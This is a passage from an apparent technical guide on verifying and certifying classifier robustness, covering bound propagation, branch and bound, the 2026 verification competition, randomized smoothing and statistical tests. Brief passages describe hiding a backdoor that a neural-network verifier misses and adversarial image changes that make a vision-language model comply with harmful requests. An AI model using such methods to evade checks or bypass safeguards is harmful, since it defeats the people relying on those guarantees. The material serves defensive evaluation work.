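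Suppose the evaluator has to prove that y stays below 3. Interval bounds fail at first, but splitting the problem into two cases is enough. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 2. If x1 is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2. In both cases y is at most 2, which is its exact maximum.

The formulas allow separate lower and upper limits for each feature, which suits attackers who can raise a feature but not lower it. In an example by Li and colleagues, the input is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier's prediction changes at 0.5. A symmetric certificate can cover only 0.1 to 0.5, while one with unequal sides covers 0 to 0.5. Their method searches for the largest such region, which may extend furthest in directions that no attacker would take. An evaluator who knows the attacker's limits can enter them directly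 instead.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

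$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2} + 1 = 2.$$

The inputs cancel, so CROWN finds the exact maximum without any split.

For a lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, because it never rises above the ReLU. The choice of slope greatly affects how tight the bound is. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x1 − x2, which guarantees only that y is at least −2. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps, so its bounds tighten the longer it runs, up to the limit of what straight lines can express.

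Linear bounds take more computation than intervals because the method carries the bound for every unit back to the input. In a fully connected network with L layers of n units, a forward pass takes on the order of Ln² multiplications and CROWN takes on the order of L²n³. For seven layers of 250 units, CROWN therefore takes roughly 1,750 times as many multiplications as a forward pass. A graphics card can do much of this work in parallel, but it can run out of memory on large networks.

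### Splitting into cases

Adding two more units to the example defeats plain CROWN:

$$y = |x_1 - x_2| + |x_1 + x_2|,$$

where each absolute value stands for a pair of ReLUs as before. The maximum is still 2, because y is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. These are the upper bounds before and after fixing the signs of the two expressions:

| Signs fixed | Cases | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
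| None | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| x1 − x2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Branch and bound automates this. It computes a bound, and if that doesn't settle the claim, it splits the problem on the sign of one undecided unit and bounds each half separately. It drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The method is complete for ReLU networks, because they become linear once every sign is fixed, but each further split can double the number of cases. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with the optimised slopes, and the β stands for the terms that bring the assumed signs into the bounds.

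More time doesn't always give a visibly better result. In the example, the overall bound is the worst bound among the open cases, so it stays at 4 until the last case has both signs fixed. A run that stops just before then returns "unknown", as it would if it had made no progress, so a timeout gives no evidence about whether the input is robust.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided ReLU with input z and output r, the program has a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

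$$r \ge 0, \quad r \ge z, \quad r \le u\,a, \quad r \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and a = 0 forces r = 0. The solver can then minimise the size of the perturbation directly, so it returns the smallest successful perturbation rather than only a yes or no at one ε. If time runs out, the solver may still have a successful perturbation and a proven lower bound, in which case the minimum lies between that bound and the size of the perturbation found.

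The work can double with each undecided unit, so it helps to compute tight ranges l and u first. These show that many units are always on or always off and so need no variable. Using this approach, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake reported in 2017 the first exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. Today's leading verifiers mostly use branch and bound on graphics cards, although α,β-CROWN still calls an integer-programming solver for smaller networks.

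### The 2026 verification competition

Developers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools took part in the latest round, whose results came out in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 claims, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit of between 20 seconds and about 20 minutes. Most tools ran on a machine with one A10G graphics card.

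α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the claims, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT third with 79%. α,β-CROWN also settled all 245 claims in a smaller second track. These are its results on some of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Seconds per claim | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
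| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

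α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about the largest network, VGG-16, which had 138 million parameters. But it left 77 of 200 claims undecided for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose attention layers involve products and other operations that are hard to bound with straight lines. *Position* calls bound propagation infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. The VGG-16 result is a narrow exception, because some of the claims allow changes to only a single pixel.

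The 94% isn't an estimate of how many inputs a verifier would settle in an ordinary evaluation. Almost a third of the claims concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the two leading tools settled all of those claims. The tools' developers also choose the settings and have seen many of the benchmarks in earlier years. On the other hand, the designers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks made them harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could certify.

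The SuperSimple baseline gives a better idea of what a non-specialist could expect. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the claim. It settled 46% of all claims, but 149 of the 150 about malware. For the malware networks, an evaluator could start with these fast methods and save branch and bound for whatever remains. The organisers hadn't received a description of the malware benchmark when they published their report, so it's unclear how closely the allowed changes match what a malware author can do.

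### Networks trained to be verified

A developer can greatly reduce the computation needed for verification by including the verifier's bound in the training loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training computes interval bounds for each training example and uses the resulting worst-case scores in the loss. Reducing this loss requires tight interval bounds. The trained network then tends to have fewer units that could be either on or off within the allowed region, so branch and bound needs fewer splits.

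The price is accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a network with tight interval bounds can represent less complicated boundaries. Newer methods therefore mix in ordinary adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{verified}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{adversarial}},$$

where the first loss is an upper bound on the worst case and the second comes from a PGD attack. SABR instead computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial example. Its training loss doesn't cover the whole allowed region, but this does no harm to the final certificate, because a separate verifier computes that afterwards.

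Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network. The last column is the sum of the certified accuracy and the timeouts, which is the highest robust accuracy still possible.

| Images and ℓ∞ size | Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) | Robust accuracy at most (%) |
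|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

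On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But certified accuracy depends on both how robust a network is and how easy it is to verify. The two networks' ranges overlap, so the wide one could be more robust and just harder to verify.

The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 830 hours of computing. Much shorter limits may be enough for comparing training methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found that the best tradeoffs between accuracy and certified accuracy stayed the same. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, though the paper describes the saving as more than tenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed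 a limit of 250 seconds per image.

They mainly argue that a single pair of accuracies, one on unaltered images and one certified, is little help in judging a training method, since changing the method's settings trades one accuracy for the other. They searched the settings of four methods, with 300 trials for each method and dataset, and compared the best tradeoffs. At the small perturbation sizes, SABR did best when accuracy on unaltered images mattered most, and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy mattered most. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the differences were modest, and plain IBP, first published in 2018, was still among the best. Much of the apparent progress at that size seems to have come from better tuning.

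Published certified accuracies may also overestimate certified accuracy on new data, even when every certificate is valid, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that others could compare results, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the tradeoffs were worse in every case.

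### Tree ensembles

Decision trees have no ReLUs, but verifying an ensemble of them involves a similar problem. The highest leaf of each tree is easy to find, yet no single input may reach all of those leaves. Take three trees whose outputs add up to a score:

- Tree A gives 3 if x is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −2 if x is above 0.4, and 2 otherwise.
- Tree C gives 1 if another feature, z, is above 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

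Adding the highest leaf values of trees A and B gives an upper bound of 6. But no input reaches both leaves, because A's requires x above 0.5 and B's requires x at or below 0.4.

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote an integer program for this problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold test and another for each leaf. Constraints ensure that the tests are consistent (x above 0.5 implies x above 0.4), that each tree uses exactly one leaf, and that the total crosses the decision boundary. The solver looks for the smallest change that satisfies them all. Since the thresholds divide each feature into a limited number of ranges, the program can also assign a separate cost to reaching each range, so it could find the minimal adversarial cost when tweets cost money to write but nothing to delete. The method is sound and complete, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of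 the ensemble.

In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues found a faster way to compute a bound by merging trees in small groups. Merging A and B leaves three possibilities, with totals of 1 for x up to 0.4, −3 between 0.4 and 0.5, and 1 above 0.5. The highest total is 1, and adding tree C's highest leaf gives a bound of 2, which is the true maximum. In a large ensemble, the method adds up the highest totals of all groups. Bigger groups give tighter bounds but take longer, and the evaluator can stop after any round with a valid certificate.

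In tests on ten datasets, this method was hundreds of times faster than the integer program. At a speed-up of 300, an hour-long check would take 12 seconds. However, the size it certifies can be smaller than the true minimum.

Veritas (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) chooses leaves one tree at a time and uses a search similar to A* to decide which combination to extend. If it chooses tree A's leaf of 3, x must be above 0.5, so tree B can add only −2 and tree C at most 1. Any input that reaches this leaf scores at most 2. Veritas can return both an upper bound on the score and a concrete input, so it can either certify an input or produce an adversarial example. Its advantage over earlier methods was greatest under strict time limits, which matters when checking thousands of inputs.

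Training can also raise the cost of evading a tree ensemble. In 2021 Yizheng Chen and colleagues let security experts specify how far an attacker could raise or lower each feature. Training then evaluates each candidate threshold as if the examples close enough to cross it moved to whichever side hurts the classifier most. This makes it less likely to choose thresholds on features that are easy to manipulate. For a Twitter spam detector, the method raised the attacker's cost to 10.6 times that of the baseline. The detector was also more accurate than one trained with a single ℓ∞ limit for all features. The gain depends on the experts' estimates, so an evaluator should recompute the minimal evasion cost under other plausible estimates.

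### When a proof is wrong

The guarantees above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, the calculation

$$(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

gives 0 for every x between 0 and 1, because the large number leaves no room for the small one. A verifier that reasons with exact numbers, or adds them in another order, gets x. It would then prove something about a function that differs from the one the computer runs. Zombori and colleagues used this effect in 2021 to build networks that fooled a complete verifier, and showed how to hide a backdoor that the verifier would miss. Adding tiny random changes to the weights stopped their particular attack.

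A more general fix is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. This makes the bounds slightly looser and can slow the calculation. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, while the fastest verifiers rely on graphics cards. The proof must also allow for rounding in the classifier itself, which can vary with hardware and software. Rounding matters most when the proven lead is tiny, and users can easily spot such certificates if the verifier reports the lead.

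Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. In the two-unit example, y can't exceed 2 within the input limits, but the input (1.00005, −1), which is just outside them, gives 2.00005. Earlier competitions tolerated such small violations, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

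Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice on a claim whose answer nobody knows. Two competition benchmarks therefore test for them:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much like the construction in the hardness proofs. The designer knows in advance that exactly half of the formulas have a solution.
- SoundnessBench has 60 claims, some of them with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks.

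SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the benchmark's hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45, proved 14 claims and gave one wrong answer. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the same benchmark and 94 across the main track. It still finished fourth overall because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero, so errors on one benchmark don't reduce its points on others. An evaluator choosing a verifier should therefore check the error counts as well as the ranking, bearing in mind that the counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

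A verifier can get credit for incorrect proofs when a benchmark has no known answers. A tool called ACT received full marks for reporting proofs of all 200 claims about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, it had proved only 35 claims, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. The transformer benchmark leaves out inputs for which a strong PGD attack had found adversarial examples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition did not confirm it.

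Writing a verifier now takes much less expert time, which makes such tests more important. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It had no recorded errors in the main track, including on the two benchmarks designed to catch them.

A quick way to look for bugs in a verifier is to run the network on random allowed inputs and compare every unit's value with the verifier's range for it. A value outside the range by more than rounding error reveals a bug. ACT includes such a check, but random inputs can miss a range that is only slightly too narrow. Some researchers want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a small independent program can check each step, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require this. Checking would catch faulty reasoning in the verifier, but unless the proof models the classifier's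 rounding, it would still apply only to an idealised version of the classifier.

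## Guarantees from random sampling

Verifiers have to bound every unit in a network, so they struggle with very large networks and unfamiliar layers. Sampling methods need only the classifier's outputs on randomly chosen inputs, but their guarantees hold only with some probability. That probability may be over the noise added to one input or over the choice of test inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

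Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that decides by vote. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise η to it many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If an attacker shifts x slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still largely overlaps the old cloud, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much. If the top class gets a share p of the votes, no ℓ2 change smaller than

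$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

alters g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so it is 0 for a share of 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%.

The proof uses the classifier whose vote share would fall most under a given change, among all those with vote share p at x. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. A change of length d reduces its share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half while d is less than R. The radius is therefore exact for a linear classifier. For example, the detector from earlier flags an input at ℓ2 distance 2 from its boundary. With σ = 1, it flags 97.7% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 2, equal to that distance.

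Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. The evaluator first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and picks the most common class. A new, much larger batch then gives a lower confidence bound on that class's share, and this bound replaces p in the formula. The second batch has to be new because the class may have led the first partly by luck. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

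The table shows how the certified radius depends on the number of passes n, for σ = 1 and a permitted error α of 0.001. The radius is largest when all n votes agree, in which case the bound on p is α^(1/n). The last column gives a typical result for the linear detector.

| Noisy passes, n | Largest certifiable radius | Typical radius when the true one is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.73 |
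| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.92 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.97 |

The number of passes needed grows rapidly with the radius, so certifying large radii soon becomes impractical. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 passes, but their formula gives about 218,000. A fixed number of passes limits the radius that can be certified, which is why published curves of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero at some radius.

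With 100,000 passes per image on a single graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours. Only 500 ImageNet images were certified, which takes about 15 hours.

Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. These radii are small by the standards of ℓ∞ benchmarks. An ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of 25 (out of 255) to each of 100 pixels, but a change of only about 0.7 to every value in a 224 × 224 picture. The usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet is 4.

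### What the certificate covers

The permitted error probability α applies to each input separately, over the random noise drawn for that input. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, an evaluator should expect up to ten false certificates. Ten errors hardly affect the overall percentage, but they matter to anyone who relies on a particular certificate.

A bigger limitation for evaluators is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the original classifier f may be as fragile as before. If someone smooths a malware detector only for the test, the certificate doesn't cover the detector in use. To get the guarantee in practice, the owner has to deploy g, which means running f many times on every incoming file.

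Voting takes fewer passes than certifying. With 100 noisy copies, g classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Within the certified radius the top class keeps more than half of the votes, but an attacker may be able to raise the abstention rate by pushing that share down to just over half, which makes a vote with few copies too close to decide. The attacker could then get past a bot detector that lets accounts through whenever it abstains, even if the detector never misclassifies an account.

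A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. *Position* describes a classifier that returns the same class with a share of 75% on every input. This classifier is useless, yet all its answers can be certified. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate for the wrong class. This does no harm in an evaluation, where the evaluator knows the true labels and counts only correct answers, but nobody has the labels when the classifier is in use.

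The standard procedure also abstains on some inputs unnecessarily, because it assumes that all the votes not cast for the top class could go to a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with a version that bounds the runner-up's share separately. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the standard version abstains, while the second version gives a radius of about 0.58σ before any allowance for sampling error. The separate bound should help most when there are many classes and a lot of noise.

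### Using fewer samples

An evaluator who only needs to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius can often stop after a few hundred votes. But recomputing the ordinary confidence bound after every vote and stopping when it looks good isn't safe, because each check adds another chance of being misled by random variation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once.

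One of his constructions checks the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and allows the k-th check an error of α/(k(k+1)). These errors add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues. Another sets up a betting game for each possible value of p that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. So if betting against some value of p ever multiplies the starting money by 1,000, the evaluator can rule that value out with a permitted error of 0.001.

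On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 votes on average to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and about 2,100 to 2,200 at radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method from 2022 needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The betting method therefore used roughly 50 to 190 times fewer votes than the usual 100,000, but only for a yes-or-no answer at one radius. Estimating p to within 0.01, as a precise robustness curve requires, still took about 200,000 votes.

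Another option is to accept smaller radii. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate that n votes recover a share of about

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the average radius that unlimited sampling would give, where z is about 3.3 for a permitted error of 0.001. They tested this on a model that answers questions about pictures. An attacker alters the picture to make the model comply with a harmful request, and a second model judges whether each answer is harmful, which reduces the problem to two classes. With 100 votes they got about half the radius that 10,000 votes gave, and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. On four graphics cards, 100 votes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. A low budget like this seems sensible for a first pass over many inputs, since it also shows which ones have no hope of a certificate.

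Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, go furthest and certify an input with a single pass. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input, measure how much it tends to overestimate on held-out data, and subtract a safety margin from every prediction. On four image datasets, the share of inputs that were correctly classified and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained with 10,000 votes.

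That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it allows an error of 25% instead of the usual 0.1% and counts a certificate with any radius above zero. At that error level, three agreeing votes are enough, because the bound on p is then 0.25^(1/3), or 0.63. Most of the 10,000 passes made the radius more precise, which this figure doesn't measure.

In ordinary smoothing, the probability holds for each input separately, whereas here it is an average over inputs from the same source as the held-out data, and an attacker's inputs do not come from that source. Training the second network saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 certified inputs, or about 200,000 compared with adaptive sampling. For a test set of 10,000 images, it would take more computation than it saves.

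### Discrete inputs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for a yes-or-no feature or the bytes of a program. But *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that randomized smoothing works with any noise, as long as one can bound how far an allowed change shifts the distribution of noisy inputs.

For example, suppose each vote hides every feature of an account with a probability of 80%. If an attacker changes m features, a vote can differ only when at least one of them is visible, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^m. The top class therefore keeps its majority as long as

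$$p - (1 - 0.8^m) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With p = 0.95, the certificate covers any two changes. Hiding 95% of the features would extend it to any 11 changes, if the classifier still got the same share of votes from the remaining 5%.

For an executable, one could cut the file into 100 pieces, classify each one alone and count the votes. If 80 pieces look malicious, an attacker who overwrites bytes in up to 29 pieces can't overturn the majority. This version uses no randomness. Voráček notes that when there are few possible noisy inputs, one can evaluate them all and get a certificate that needs no allowance for sampling error. Inserting bytes near the start of a file pushes everything after them into different pieces, so the guarantee fails unless the pieces follow the file's own sections. Adding many new, harmless pieces is also a problem.

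### How many inputs to test

The evaluator also samples when choosing which inputs to test. For a robust accuracy ρ measured on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm\, 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

At 60% robust accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 250 inputs, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. Samples of real offenders are often much smaller than image test sets. In the Twitter study, purchased activity could get 70% of 41 flagged accounts past the detector, with a margin of about 14 points.

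The margin accounts only for chance in drawing the inputs, not for adversarial examples that the attack missed. On the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier table, APGD-CE alone overestimated robust accuracy by at least 2.6 points, but its margin with 10,000 images would be only about 0.9 points. Adding inputs would narrow the margin without correcting the overestimate. When the margin is already smaller than the likely error from missed adversarial examples, extra computation is better used on a stronger attack.

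The margin is also valid only if the test inputs resemble those the classifier will receive. Last year's malware, for example, is not a random sample of next year's, and no formula corrects for the difference.

### Comparing two models

Testing two models on the same inputs makes the comparison much sharper. Suppose the results on 1,000 inputs are these:

| | Model B robust | Model B fooled |
|---|---|---|
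| Model A robust | 540 | 60 |
| Model A fooled | 30 | 370 |

Model A has a robust accuracy of 60% and model B 57%. If these figures came from two separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.3 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 3. If both models were instead tested on the same 1,000 inputs and agreed on 910, the gap would depend only on the other 90, which split 60 to 30 in favor of A. If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 trials.

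Testing both models on the same inputs reduces the margin of error on the difference between them to 1.9 points. Separate samples would need about 5,400 inputs per model to achieve the same margin. Sharing inputs helps most when the models tend to fail on the same ones, and only a little when their failures are unrelated. It doesn't correct for an attack that suits one model better than the other.

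Checking the results as they come in raises the error rate. Suppose two models are equally robust, and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the evaluator tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of inputs in advance and test once. Otherwise the evaluator can test at the 1% level at each of five checks, or use a confidence sequence.

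Comparing many models also increases the chance of a false finding. In 20 independent comparisons between equally robust models, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%.

The evaluator can check any adversarial example directly, so trying more attacks on the same input can only bring the upper bound on robust accuracy closer to the true value. But if the classifier itself is random, repeated attempts may succeed by chance, so the evaluator should run each successful example through the classifier again.

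### PROSAC

A margin describes one attack with one group of settings, but an attacker may choose other settings, such as more steps or a different step size. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model is safe whichever settings the attacker picks from a stated list.

They define the risk as the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attack changes its answer. In their experiments, a model is safe if this risk is at most 10% for every setting. The test starts by assuming the opposite, that some setting has a risk above 10%. It then asks how surprising the observed results would be. If a setting succeeds on k of n inputs, its p-value is

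$$\min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(k/n)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, 0.1) \le k\big) \Big\}, \qquad h(r) = r\ln\frac{r}{0.1} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{0.9},$$

where Bin(n, 0.1) is the number of successes in n trials with a 10% chance each. With 1,000 images, 80 successes give a p-value of about 0.048 and 81 give about 0.063. The test declares a model safe only if the largest p-value over all settings is at most 0.05, so the most successful setting may succeed on no more than 80 images.

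Using the largest p-value removes the need to correct for multiple tests. If a model is unsafe, at least one setting has a true risk above 10%, and the p-value for that setting has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or below. The largest p-value is at least as large as that one, so an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of passing, over the random choice of images and the randomness in the attack.

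Attacking 1,000 images with every setting takes a lot of computation, so the researchers search for the worst setting by fitting a statistical model to the p-values found so far and using it to choose which setting to try next. In one test with 100 settings, this search gave a higher p-value than trying them all, which is the more cautious result.

This shortcut has weaker theoretical support than the test itself. To keep the 5% guarantee, the evaluator has to use a stricter threshold, but the theorem gives the size of the adjustment only up to an unknown constant. The published algorithm is also supposed to estimate the maximum p-value, but it returns the average of the p-values it tried, which apart from noise can't exceed that maximum. With a list of 100 settings, it seems better to run them all and take the largest p-value.

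Feng and colleagues applied the test to nine ImageNet models with two white-box and two black-box attacks. Vision transformers did better than convolutional networks, larger models did better than smaller ones, and adversarial training generally helped but reduced accuracy somewhat. The white-box attacks did more damage even at smaller perturbation sizes.

The definition of risk somewhat favours inaccurate models, because an input that the model gets wrong without any attack doesn't count against it. A model that was always wrong would pass, so the evaluator should report ordinary accuracy next to the verdict.

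PROSAC's guarantee covers one attack, a finite list of settings, one norm and one perturbation size. Although the paper's title uses the word "certification", the guarantee doesn't extend to perturbations that the attack doesn't find. A defence that hides its gradients could therefore pass with PGD and fail with Square Attack. An evaluator can add more attacks and again take the largest p-value, but the guarantee still covers only the attacks tested.

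The guarantee also limits only the chance of passing a model that is too risky, not the chance of failing one that is acceptable. A model with a true risk of 9% will usually fail the test with 1,000 images, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can be too cautious.

### Noise rates and the CLEVER score

Some evaluations use random noise instead of an attacker and estimate how often it causes an error, a property known as probabilistic robustness. If 10,000 random changes to an input cause no error, the true error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Estimating much smaller rates this way takes too many passes through the classifier. Webb and colleagues proposed a more efficient technique in 2019, but Cohen and colleagues decided against using it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

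An error rate of this kind is useful for a camera in bad weather, but it is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, and an input lies at ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary. An attacker can cross the boundary with a change of length just over 1. A random change of length 5 moves the input only about 0.09 toward or away from the boundary on average, and has less than a one-in-10^27 chance of crossing it. Smoothing also uses the classifier's behaviour under noise, but it gets a guarantee against attackers by replacing the classifier with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

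The CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses random samples to estimate the smallest change to an input that causes an error. Suppose the true class leads by a margin of 2, and the lead never shrinks by more than 4 per unit of change anywhere near the input. Then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can cause an error. This would be a certificate if the limit of 4 were proven, but CLEVER only estimates that limit. It computes the gradient at many batches of random points around the input, records the steepest slope in each batch, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the steepest slope overall.

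The extrapolation can miss a small region where the lead falls much faster. If the slope reaches 40 there, the guaranteed distance is 0.05 rather than 0.5, but the score may stay close to 0.5. Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, and showed that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. The earlier filter that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth is an extreme case. Its gradient is zero, so it gets an infinite score, although it hardly limits an attacker.

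Weng and colleagues responded with a version that handles such filters the same way attackers do, which helps once someone has noticed the filter. The score can still be a quick way to compare similar undefended models, but it fails in the same cases as gradient attacks, so agreement between the two should add little confidence.

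## Attacks and certificates compared on the same models

The most direct way to measure how far an attack overshoots is to solve the same inputs exactly and compare the results, but this is feasible only on small models. Marro and Lombardi did this for 18 small networks and published the results as the UG100 dataset.

Nine of the networks classify MNIST digits and nine classify CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, the researchers trained three architectures in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus pruning that makes a network easier to verify. The networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. On about 2,250 test images per dataset, the researchers used seven attacks to search for the smallest ℓ∞ change that alters the prediction. They then used MIPVerify, the integer-programming method of Tjeng and colleagues, to look for the true minimum.

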